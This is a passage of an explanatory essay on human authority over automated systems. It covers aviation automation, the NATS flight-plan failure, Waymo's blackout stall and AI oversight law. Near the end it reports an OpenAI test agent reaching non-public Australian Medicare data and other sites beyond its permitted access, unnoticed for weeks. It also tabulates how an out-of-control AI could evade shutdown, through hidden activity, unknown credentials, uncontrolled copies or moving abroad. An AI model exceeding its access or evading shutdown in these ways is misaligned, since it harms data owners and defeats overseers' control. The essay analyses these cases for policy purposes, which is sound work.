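| Do pilots know about it? | Most did not | Yes, through compulsory training | Yes | Yes |
| What sets it off? | A high reading from one sensor | A high reading that both sensors support | A predicted crash | A button, or signs that the pilot may be in trouble |
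| How long does it act? | Repeatedly, as long as the reading stayed high | Once for each high reading | A few seconds | Until the aircraft has stopped |
| How can the pilot stop it? | By cutting power to the stabiliser motor | The same way, and the control column alone is enough to counter it | With an override | By switching it off and flying by hand |

The two versions of MCAS do the same job on the same aircraft, so comparing them explains more than comparing an airliner with a fighter, where the aircraft, pilots and dangers all differ. But Boeing changed the sensors, limits, messages and training together, so the later record can't show which change mattered most.

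The crashes suggest that the best way to protect the pilots' authority was to make MCAS weak enough for them to overpower. Pilots need to be told about a fault, but they may still not recognise it in time, and a working off switch helps only if they do. The limit on how far MCAS can push the nose down protects even a slow or confused crew.

That wouldn't work for Auto GCAS, which has to be strong enough to pull an aircraft out of a dive. It relies on acting rarely, late and briefly. Autoland acts for many minutes, so the pilots depend on being able to switch it off.

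An off switch doesn't help a pilot who gets opposite orders from two authorities that both seem legitimate. The captain of the Tupolev in the Überlingen collision could disobey either the controller or TCAS, but he needed to know beforehand which to disobey. The order of precedence must also be the same for everyone. Even a worse rule than ICAO's might have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it.

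### Whether these cases carry over to routine work

An obvious objection is that these systems work under unusually favourable conditions. Everyone agrees that an F-16 shouldn't hit the ground, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The decision takes a second, and the pilot would probably die otherwise. A grid operator or a hospital has to weigh costs against risks all day, often with no clearly safe option. Fighter pilots also train far more intensively than most people who supervise machines.

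The objection is weaker than it looks for TCAS and MCAS, because both are part of ordinary airline flying. Auto GCAS also runs in the background on routine flights. Most of the time it correctly does not intervene, and an automatic controller in a power station needs that ability just as much.

But the objection is right that an emergency action is safe for a network only if its effects on the rest of the network are safe too. The relays that disconnected Spanish solar farms protected the farms' equipment, much as Auto GCAS protects a fighter, but they helped spread the blackout. TCAS deals with this problem by coordinating the two aircraft before either crew acts, and operators could similarly stagger relay settings on a grid so that plants don't all disconnect together.

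Systems that rarely intervene also let pilots stay in practice, whereas automation that does the routine work can erode their skill, as Bainbridge warned. Auto GCAS's record of saving 13 pilots is therefore little evidence about the effect of an autopilot that flies most of every trip. The principle from these designs that best applies to routine automation is to give a machine only as much power as its purpose needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

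### The five powers in the cockpit

Manufacturers, air forces and regulators, not pilots, set the goals and limits of all these systems years before the flight. That is acceptable, even necessary, when there is no time to deliberate, but the people who set the limits must understand what they have approved. The FAA certified an aircraft whose original MCAS could repeat its command until the pilots lost control.

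In both civilian disasters, knowledge was the power people most lacked. MAX pilots had no description of the software and often no working message about its sensors. At Überlingen, the controller did not know that his own alert was off or that TCAS had contradicted him. The BFU recommended that aircraft automatically send resolution advisories to the controller's screen, which would spare the crew from reporting them during an emergency.

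A person can intervene in time if the machine is designed to allow it. The limit on MCAS allows airline pilots to intervene. An F-16 pilot can override the system, but not while unconscious. In that case, his authority lies in having accepted the system before take-off.

Pilots can fly without any of these systems, but they lose a layer of protection. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that some aircraft fly over Europe every day with TCAS out of service or set to announce traffic without giving instructions. This is tolerable because controllers normally keep aircraft apart, but engineers invented TCAS for situations in which controllers fail to do so.

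Accountability depends on investigators looking beyond the people whose actions immediately caused an accident. German law directed the BFU to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. Its report lists the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent as immediate causes, but it also cites the contradictory regulations and the managers who let one controller work alone at night. If the BFU had stopped at the immediate causes, two airlines could have kept teaching their pilots opposite rules.

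## When the human backup is overwhelmed: British air traffic control and San Francisco robotaxis

Pilots can fly without TCAS or Auto GCAS because flying is still their job. In some other services, machines do almost all the routine work and a small staff takes over when they can't. On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control stopped, and the staff who took over could handle less than a tenth of the usual number of plans. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, sent requests for human help faster than staff could respond.

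The staff in both cases had the right to act and knew how to do the work. But there were too few of them, so they lost effective authority even though they still had the skills that Bainbridge worried operators would lose.

### One flight plan, two places called DVL

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace files a flight plan, which describes the route partly as a list of named positions called waypoints. For flights in Europe, Eurocontrol checks the plan, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries on the route. In Britain it goes to NATS, the company that controls air traffic between airports. A NATS program called FPRSA-R picks out the British part of the route, and another system stores it until controllers need it.

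Waypoint names aren't always unique. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another one, according to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority appointed. At 08:32 on 28 August, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and processed it in five steps:

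1. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point. The first two candidates were missing from the airline's original plan, so the program rejected them.
3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The flight therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before it arrived. The program treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that it couldn't pass false data to controllers.
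5. The backup computer took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected itself too.

All of this took less than 20 seconds. NATS (2023) said both computers had failed safely, and they did stop as their designers intended.

NATS defends that design, arguing that the program couldn't tell whether it had received one bad plan or the first of many, and that a controller working from wrong data could put aircraft in danger. The panel thought the system should have set the plan aside and continued processing the others. In tests in June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to a person and kept running, which strengthened the panel's case. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the relevant check when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS hadn't known about the check, so it had no reason to notice that it was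 missing.

The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds. This separation protected the service against a broken machine, but not against a mistake in the software that both machines ran. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans.

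A backup that doesn't share the primary system's fault can shorten an outage. Insurance Journal's *UK Air-Traffic Outage Caused by Radar Canceled 150 Flights* (2025) reports that when NATS had a radar problem on 30 July 2025, it quickly switched to its backup system and flights restarted that afternoon. Even a working backup may not prevent disruption, though. NATS reduced traffic while it made the switch, and 150 flights were canceled.

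### Sixty plans an hour

FPRSA-R normally handled 700 to 800 plans in a busy hour. When it stopped, staff had to type plans in at seven terminals usually used to correct the few plans the software rejected, and they could enter only about 60 an hour. NATS's other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but nobody there had trained to enter complete plans.

Controllers still had some data at first, because the system stores the next four hours of flight plans. But aircraft change their routes, speeds and departure times, so the stored plans soon go out of date. Staff therefore concentrated on aircraft that were already flying, including transatlantic flights. In its final investigation, NATS found that its teams had different ideas of how much time the stored plans gave them. Some expected to need restrictions only near the end of the four hours, while air traffic control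 staff planned to impose them earlier.

| Time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops | No special limit |
| 11:00 | The first restriction begins | 360 |
| 12:30 | The restriction tightens as the stored plans run out | 60 |
| 13:00 | The restriction tightens again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions | Rising |
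| 18:03 | The last restriction ends | No special limit |

Nobody reported a safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. NATS staff found 365 flights that could safely operate beyond the permitted number. They kept control of British airspace by cutting traffic to a level they could manage, and passengers and airlines bore the cost. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

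NATS calculated that it would need about 200 extra typists on the roster during the busiest seven months of the year to reach 80% of the automatic capacity, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one failure as expensive as this every seven to nine years. But even 80% would have left some flights on the ground, and NATS expected that much manual entry to introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that full manual cover wasn't justified and recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements that would delay restrictions or make them milder.

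### Why the repair took six hours

The faulty plan was at the front of a queue in the system that passes messages to FPRSA-R. That system removed a message only after FPRSA-R had acknowledged it, and FPRSA-R stopped before acknowledging the plan. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, FPRSA-R received the same plan and stopped again.

Engineers had set up a second queue to hold back new messages and believed that no data was reaching FPRSA-R. They therefore ruled out a single bad flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault.

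It was also a public holiday, and the engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home. After remote attempts failed, the engineer took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff waited more than three hours before calling a more senior specialist, and more than four before calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems and understood how they interacted. The company estimates it found the solution within half an hour. Once FPRSA-R was running again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes.

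The staff followed NATS's procedure for getting help, but the procedure didn't set a time limit for moving on to the next expert. NATS concluded that contacting the manufacturer earlier would most likely have shortened the failure. It also found that nobody had been responsible for overseeing the whole incident, and that someone in that role might have called for help sooner. NATS had based its rosters on planned maintenance, so it had fewer experts on site on a busy holiday than on an ordinary working day. The panel recommended matching the number of skilled engineers on site to the amount of air traffic.

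The panel was also concerned about how well NATS understood its own systems. NATS wrote that keeping an up-to-date map of all of them was "effectively impossible" and classed this as a minor finding, but the panel called it a major one. The replacement for FPRSA-R was due in 2015 but is now scheduled for 2030, by which time the people who know how to maintain the old system will have retired. Skills can therefore disappear among the engineers who repair the automation as well as the operators who work with it.

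### What followed the British review

The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government, airlines and airports, including that the whole industry regularly rehearse major failures. An inquiry into an earlier NATS failure, in December 2014, had already criticised the lack of planning and coordination for such events.

Tim Alderslade, chief executive of the trade body Airlines UK, said in *UK airlines response to Independent report into August 2023 NATS IT failure* (2024) that there was clear evidence that NATS's "basic resilience planning and procedures were not adequate". Airlines had good reason to be angry, having spent about £65 million dealing with the disruption. But the panel also criticised them for refusing to help it survey passengers, and criticised some for not properly looking after stranded passengers.

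The CAA's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 every recommendation was either complete or part of continuing work. According to an earlier CAA progress report (2025), continuing work can include actions that an organisation has planned into new processes but that haven't yet produced results. So although no recommendation remains open, a rehearsal would be better evidence that Britain could now handle a similar failure.

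### San Francisco without traffic lights

The San Francisco power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, and affected about 30% of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, a junction where everyone stops and then takes turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm its choice before it moves. This is a form of *remote assistance*, in which staff elsewhere respond to a car's query or suggest what to do while its software keeps driving.

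Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in already congested streets. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing about the stoppage. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

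Waymo and the city each emphasise the figure that suits them. The figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because one counts crossings and the other counts cars, and a car may have crossed many junctions before stalling. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand, but the power cut doesn't excuse Waymo for cars that stopped in front of emergency vehicles.

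### How the queue grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly requests can overwhelm remote staff. As long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them:

cars waiting = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

wait for the newest car = cars waiting ÷ answers per minute

Suppose 60 cars request help each minute and 40 staff each answer one request a minute. The backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest one will wait 15 minutes. These numbers and the variations in the table are invented because Waymo hasn't published the real ones.

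| Situation | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the newest car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 requests a minute, 40 staff | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Ten more staff | 300 | 6 minutes |
| Each answer takes two minutes | 1,200 | 60 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 0 | Almost none |
| Every 20 waiting cars cause one more request a minute | About 1,330 | 33 minutes |

The last row accounts for cars that get stuck behind stalled cars and then need help themselves. A real backlog would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests and the company has a limited number of cars, but by then most of the fleet might be stopped in the street.

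The queue also lasts longer than the problem that caused it. If requests in the first example fall to 30 a minute after half an hour, staff can reduce the backlog by only ten cars a minute, so clearing it takes another hour.

The same staff could look more than sufficient on an ordinary day. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs help 1% of the time, so on average ten need help at any moment. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 40 will almost never need help at once. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. The British backup computer was inadequate for a similar reason, since the flight plan that stopped the first computer was certain to stop the second.

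Britain's queue of flight plans would have been even longer if NATS hadn't restricted flights. With 800 plans arriving each hour and staff entering 60, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour. After four hours, 2,960 plans would have been waiting, and staff would have needed about 49 hours to type them.

NATS avoided this by having Eurocontrol hold aircraft at their departure airports, where they could wait safely. Waymo could stop accepting passengers, but the cars already on the road still had to find somewhere to park, and some had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out to get there.

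### Waymo's remedy

Waymo's main remedy was to let its cars make more decisions on their own. It says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when the service was new. It has since been updating its cars with information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, halving the number of requests eliminates the queue, while adding ten staff only halves it.

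This is a strong argument that autonomy can strengthen human authority. A person who confirms 40 routine crossings an hour can't attend to the car blocking an ambulance. If the cars handle the crossings, staff can deal with the exceptions. This would also be far cheaper than keeping hundreds of people ready for a power cut that may come once in several years.

Whether the change is safe depends on how often staff overruled the cars. If they approved nearly every crossing, the requests delayed cars and rarely changed what they did. But if staff often told cars to wait because of a pedestrian or a fire engine, removing the requests could reduce stalling but cause collisions. Waymo's account gives no figure for how often staff disagreed with a car. The company could publish that figure, along with the number of collisions and near misses at dark signals before and after the update.

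The update also prepares the cars mainly for another power cut. An earthquake might knock out the traffic lights, block the road with rubble and disable the mobile network at the same time. Cars with better information about dark signals could still overwhelm the staff with requests for help with the rubble, or have no way to send them.

Waymo told the hearing that it had also trained more staff for its emergency hotline and started sorting problems by urgency. Sorting can matter more to the city than the average wait, even though it doesn't shorten the queue. In the example, the newest car waits 15 minutes if staff answer requests in order. If that car is blocking a fire station, moving it to the front gets it an answer in about a minute and barely delays the others.

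### What the critics want

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, objects to what the cars did while they waited. When a car can't continue its journey, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that this condition needs a minimum standard, because otherwise stopping in a busy lane might qualify.

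The answer affects how regulators should classify the car. On the industry's usual scale, a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, while a level 4 system must reach a safe state without one. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, even though a robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat.

Smith's argument points to another remedy, making waiting harmless. A car that parks at the kerb before asking for help can wait 15 minutes without blocking anyone. Waymo would then need fewer staff for the same safety, although passengers would still be stuck. Some streets have no free kerb, so this wouldn't always be possible.

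Shortly after the power cut, Smith also speculated about why the robotaxis got stuck. The wireless network might have failed, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff made. He also suspected that the company managed its queue poorly, since photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if they treat each car's request as a separate problem. Waymo's explanation that there was a backlog fits this last suspicion but doesn't settle whether the network failed or the cars rejected suggestions.

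His criticism of Waymo's openness has held up well. The company apologised at the hearing but declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had per remote operator, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. The ratio of cars to operators wouldn't be enough to show whether Waymo had enough staff, because the operators' speed and the size of the surge matter just as much. But without that ratio, the city can't do even a rough version of the queue calculation.

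### Ordering cars out of an area

Under a California law known as AB 1777, emergency officials can order driverless cars to leave an area or stay out of it, without waiting for the company to notice that its cars are in the way. They do this with a *geofence*, a boundary on a digital map. At the hearing, San Francisco officials said they expected Waymo to comply with these orders. They also complained that the company had been unacceptably slow to answer emergency services and other city staff, taking almost an hour in one case.

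A geofence gives the fire service effective authority over a whole fleet with one instruction, which is much better than telephoning about each car. It works best before the cars arrive. A car that has already stalled and is waiting for remote staff may be unable to leave when ordered, unless its software can find a way out without their help or the order moves it to the front of the queue. So a company should have to show that its cars can carry out such an order while its remote staff are overloaded.

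Somebody has to remove a car that can't move by itself. Waymo says in its blog post that it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but at the hearing both Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too heavily on them. In a blackout or an earthquake, the city has no firefighters to spare for moving taxis. Waymo's own retrieval crews are therefore part of its fallback capacity, and the city should count them along with the people answering requests.

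The supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to work with SFCTA on communication rules and plans for major emergencies, using a federal grant. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for such planning, and a federal advisory committee recommended emergency scenario planning in late 2024. The government has since disbanded the committee.

### The five powers in a surge

**Setting goals and limits.** The CAA could have audited the changes to FPRSA-R but chose not to, partly because it judged that a failure wouldn't endanger aircraft. It was right about the danger, but without an audit it had no check of its own on whether flights could continue if the software stopped. The panel wants the CAA to consider lost capacity as well as safety when it decides what to audit. In San Francisco, Waymo decided when its cars should request help, and later chose on its own to have them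 do so less often. Local officials could question that choice but had little power over it, whatever controls national laws on automated vehicles may add.

NATS engineers had alarms, logs and full access to their systems, but only the manufacturer's staff knew where the faulty plan was. Ten weeks after the San Francisco stoppage, the supervisors still lacked basic facts about it.

Intervening in time depended on controlling demand. NATS couldn't enter flight plans any faster, but it could reduce the number of flights before the stored data ran out. That gave it far more effective authority than Spain's grid operators had when they couldn't switch reactors by hand fast enough. Waymo could also reduce demand by suspending its service, but by the time it did, cars waiting for help were already stuck in the street. A company could set a limit in advance, for example by sending cars to park whenever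 the expected wait for help exceeds two minutes.

**Taking over or doing without the system** depends on how much work people can handle, and how quickly. Both NATS and Waymo could truthfully have said beforehand that people were available as a backup. A regulator should ask how many cases an hour those people can handle, how soon they can start, how long they can continue, and what happens to the cases that must wait. The answers should come from a drill in which everything goes wrong at once, because both companies would have looked well prepared on a normal day.

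The weakest form of accountability was financial. NATS expected to pay a penalty of about £1.8 million for 2023, roughly 2% of what the failure cost everyone else. The panel recommended that the CAA consider stronger financial incentives but rejected making NATS liable for the full cost, which could have been out of proportion to its income. Passengers could reclaim reasonable expenses from their airlines but had no right to the usual fixed compensation, because the failure counted as an extraordinary circumstance. A company that pays so little of the cost of a failure has only a weak financial reason to employ backup staff who may not be needed for years.

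## Laws and public powers over autonomous systems

Laws can give companies a reason to prepare for failures that would otherwise cost them little. The European Union requires makers of some AI systems to design them so people can oversee them. Britain has decided that a company, not the person in the driving seat, should answer for how an automated car drives. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, wants every autonomous ship to have a human master.

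As of autumn 2026, the main duties under all three schemes have not taken effect, so nobody can judge the schemes by their results yet. An incident in Australia and a study of American electricity law are better evidence of what governments can do now.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. The rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies first to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

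- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 requires a set number of people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

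The overseers' abilities only need to be "appropriate and proportionate". This is sensible for a controller that acts within milliseconds, because nobody could interrupt it in time. But a provider could also argue that close oversight isn't appropriate for a system that it chose to make fast.

A system can halt safely and still disrupt the service that depends on it, as the British flight-plan failure showed. Article 14 doesn't require a deployer to keep enough trained staff to run the service after someone presses the stop button.

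### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, AI in infrastructure is high-risk if its maker intends it as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* on ai-act-law.eu. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes this category as a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once.

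The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic | Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Software that analyses traffic flow but changes nothing itself |
| Water and gas | An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
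| Electricity | Software that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Software that warns the control room of a likely outage |

The Commission's electricity examples are hard to tell apart. It doesn't classify the outage warning as high-risk, partly because an operator decides how to respond, but the software in the high-risk example also only supports a decision. Software that ranks switching options to prevent an overload, like the system described in the section on control rooms, resembles both examples.

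The Commission also reasons, correctly, that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. A missed warning could matter more, because operators who have relied on the software for years may stop looking for the signs themselves. The Commission answers that the warning is only one of several safety measures, which is reassuring as long as the company maintains the others.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place software that forecasts grid imbalances for the next 15 minutes outside the high-risk category. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect the stability of the grid, but sees no direct link between the software and the harm. The final version could classify some of the draft's examples differently.

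The Act covers only AI, which leaves out a lot of automation that can do as much damage. For example, the relays that disconnected Spanish solar farms followed fixed thresholds, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to check them.

### The delay to December 2027

The European Union's high-risk duties for AI in infrastructure were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, begin in August 2028.

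Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. Without an agreed test, a company can't easily prove that its stop button is good enough. But the delay matters for longer than sixteen months, because the high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A city that installs AI traffic control in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

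Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that companies are adopting AI in American infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

### Britain's answer: a company instead of a driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring the road in case they need to intervene. The company that puts the vehicle forward for approval, called the authorised self-driving entity, must make sure it keeps meeting this standard.

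The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, prosecutors can't charge her with offences that arise from the driving, although she still has duties such as insuring the car. If the car reaches its limits, it must prompt her to take over and give her time to prepare. She loses her immunity when that time runs out. The car must also be able to remain safe if she doesn't respond.

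A car with nobody in charge, such as a robotaxi, also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. The operator and the authorised entity can be the same firm. If a British fleet stalled as Waymo's did in San Francisco, the regulator could at least suspend the operator's licence.

This arrangement directly remedies what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, because it doesn't blame a person for driving she wasn't doing. The regulator depends on the company's own safety data, which is the arrangement's weak point, so the Act makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do.

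Parliament left many details to later regulations, including what an operator must do to get a licence. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small pilot schemes for passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

### The ship's master ashore

The IMO's working group on autonomous ships agreed that every such ship, however autonomous, should still have a human master, the person traditionally responsible for a ship. The master needn't be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Masters may hand over to one another during a voyage, provided that only one is responsible at any time.

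The rule avoids the confusion at Überlingen, where a crew had two authorities and no clear rule about which took precedence. But it doesn't guarantee effective authority, because a master ashore may know the ship only through its sensors and a satellite link, and a storm that makes intervention necessary may also cut off both.

The working group also accepted that one master might be responsible for several ships under certain conditions. As with robotaxis, the safe number depends on how many ships could need help at once for the same reason, such as a loss of satellite positioning.

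The IMO's code for autonomous ships covers cargo vessels and is voluntary at first. Under the timetable the IMO set in 2025, governments were to adopt the voluntary version in May 2026, gain experience with it, and then adopt a mandatory code that takes effect on 1 January 2032.

| | EU, Article 14 | Britain | IMO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duty | The provider, then the deployer | The authorised company and the licensed operator | The ship's master, aboard or ashore |
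| What a person must be able to do | Understand, override and stop the system | Take over after a request and enough time, if anyone is in charge | Intervene when necessary |
| When the duties become binding | December 2027 | Second half of 2027, as planned in 2025 | 2032, as planned in 2025 |

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a public-policy researcher, thinks rules on human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of overseers with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the task, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

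He also concludes that the rules legitimise the systems they are supposed to restrain. An official who doubts an algorithm can approve it anyway, on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. The vendor can blame the same person when something goes wrong.

A simple calculation illustrates the danger:

errors that get through = errors the system makes × (1 − share that people catch)

Suppose an AI adviser makes 10 dangerous recommendations in every 1,000. A regulator who assumes that operators catch 95% of them expects one to get through in every 2,000 recommendations and approves the system. If operators catch only 40%, 12 get through in every 2,000. The regulator might have refused the system without an operator to rely on.

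Green proposes giving institutions a larger role in oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Green wrote about government decisions, many of them in courts and welfare offices, where the facts are often disputed and nobody learns quickly whether a decision was right. A grid operator, by contrast, can often check advice against a measured voltage. The medical experiments also suggest that oversight can sometimes work, but the results varied so much with participants' experience that regulators should test the people who will do the overseeing.

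Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires the overseer to be able to understand the system and stop it, not just to be present. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators could check this. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and a training course, but testing whether oversight works requires giving real operators wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. Article 14's requirement about automation bias is especially easy to satisfy on paper, since operators can know about the bias and still be affected by it.

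Another response is to make safety depend less on the overseer. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that considers putting non-AI safety functions around equipment controlled by AI. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes a similar proposal for AI agents that run scientific computers, arguing that the agent proposing an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A simple device that prevents a breaker from opening above a certain load does not rely on an overseer who may be tired or may defer to a confident recommendation.

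These replies weaken Green's objection only where somebody puts them into practice. If a regulator accepts a job description as proof of oversight, his criticism applies in full.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Article 14, the British licence and the human master all concern systems that somebody has put into service. The Australian government hadn't bought or approved the system that entered its health portal in June 2026.

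On 18 June, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, an agent searching for answers gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after its agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face in July.

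It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney after the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said staff had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said they had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts instead of ministers.

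Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents reached data on at least five federal and state government websites. Anthropic, a competitor, told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records of its models' activity and found no Australian cases.

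The government has set up a task force and is reviewing its own computer systems. It is also examining whether the breach violated Australian law and considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome such a duty.

A reporting duty would fix only part of the delay. The government received the email 84 days after the breach. OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach for at least the first six weeks, so a duty to report within two days of discovery would have changed nothing until August. Finding out sooner requires someone to monitor the agents as they work. Kwon said that OpenAI now does this during training, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. The company told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, which suggests the change has helped. But that breach happened after the company had added precautions, so faster reporting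 doesn't necessarily prevent breaches.

Headlines called the agent "rogue". DeBardeleben objects to that word in the Hugging Face case because the agent kept pursuing its assigned task after the barriers around it failed. People had chosen the task and relied on those barriers. The word is also misleading for the Medicare breach if it distracts from how the company set up and monitored its tests.

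### Whether the United States could cut the power

The agent kept its access to the Australian portal because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, that even if officials knew an AI system was out of control, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

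Cutting power is the last of six steps in their account, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the problem | The developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
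| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on equipment the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force a disconnection from the network | Network companies | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal powers |
| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system moves abroad |

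Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical agent that is only moderately dangerous, because officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat. A mid-sized firm has adapted the agent from a licensed model and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent has gained access to several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The model's original developer has no control over the agent, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

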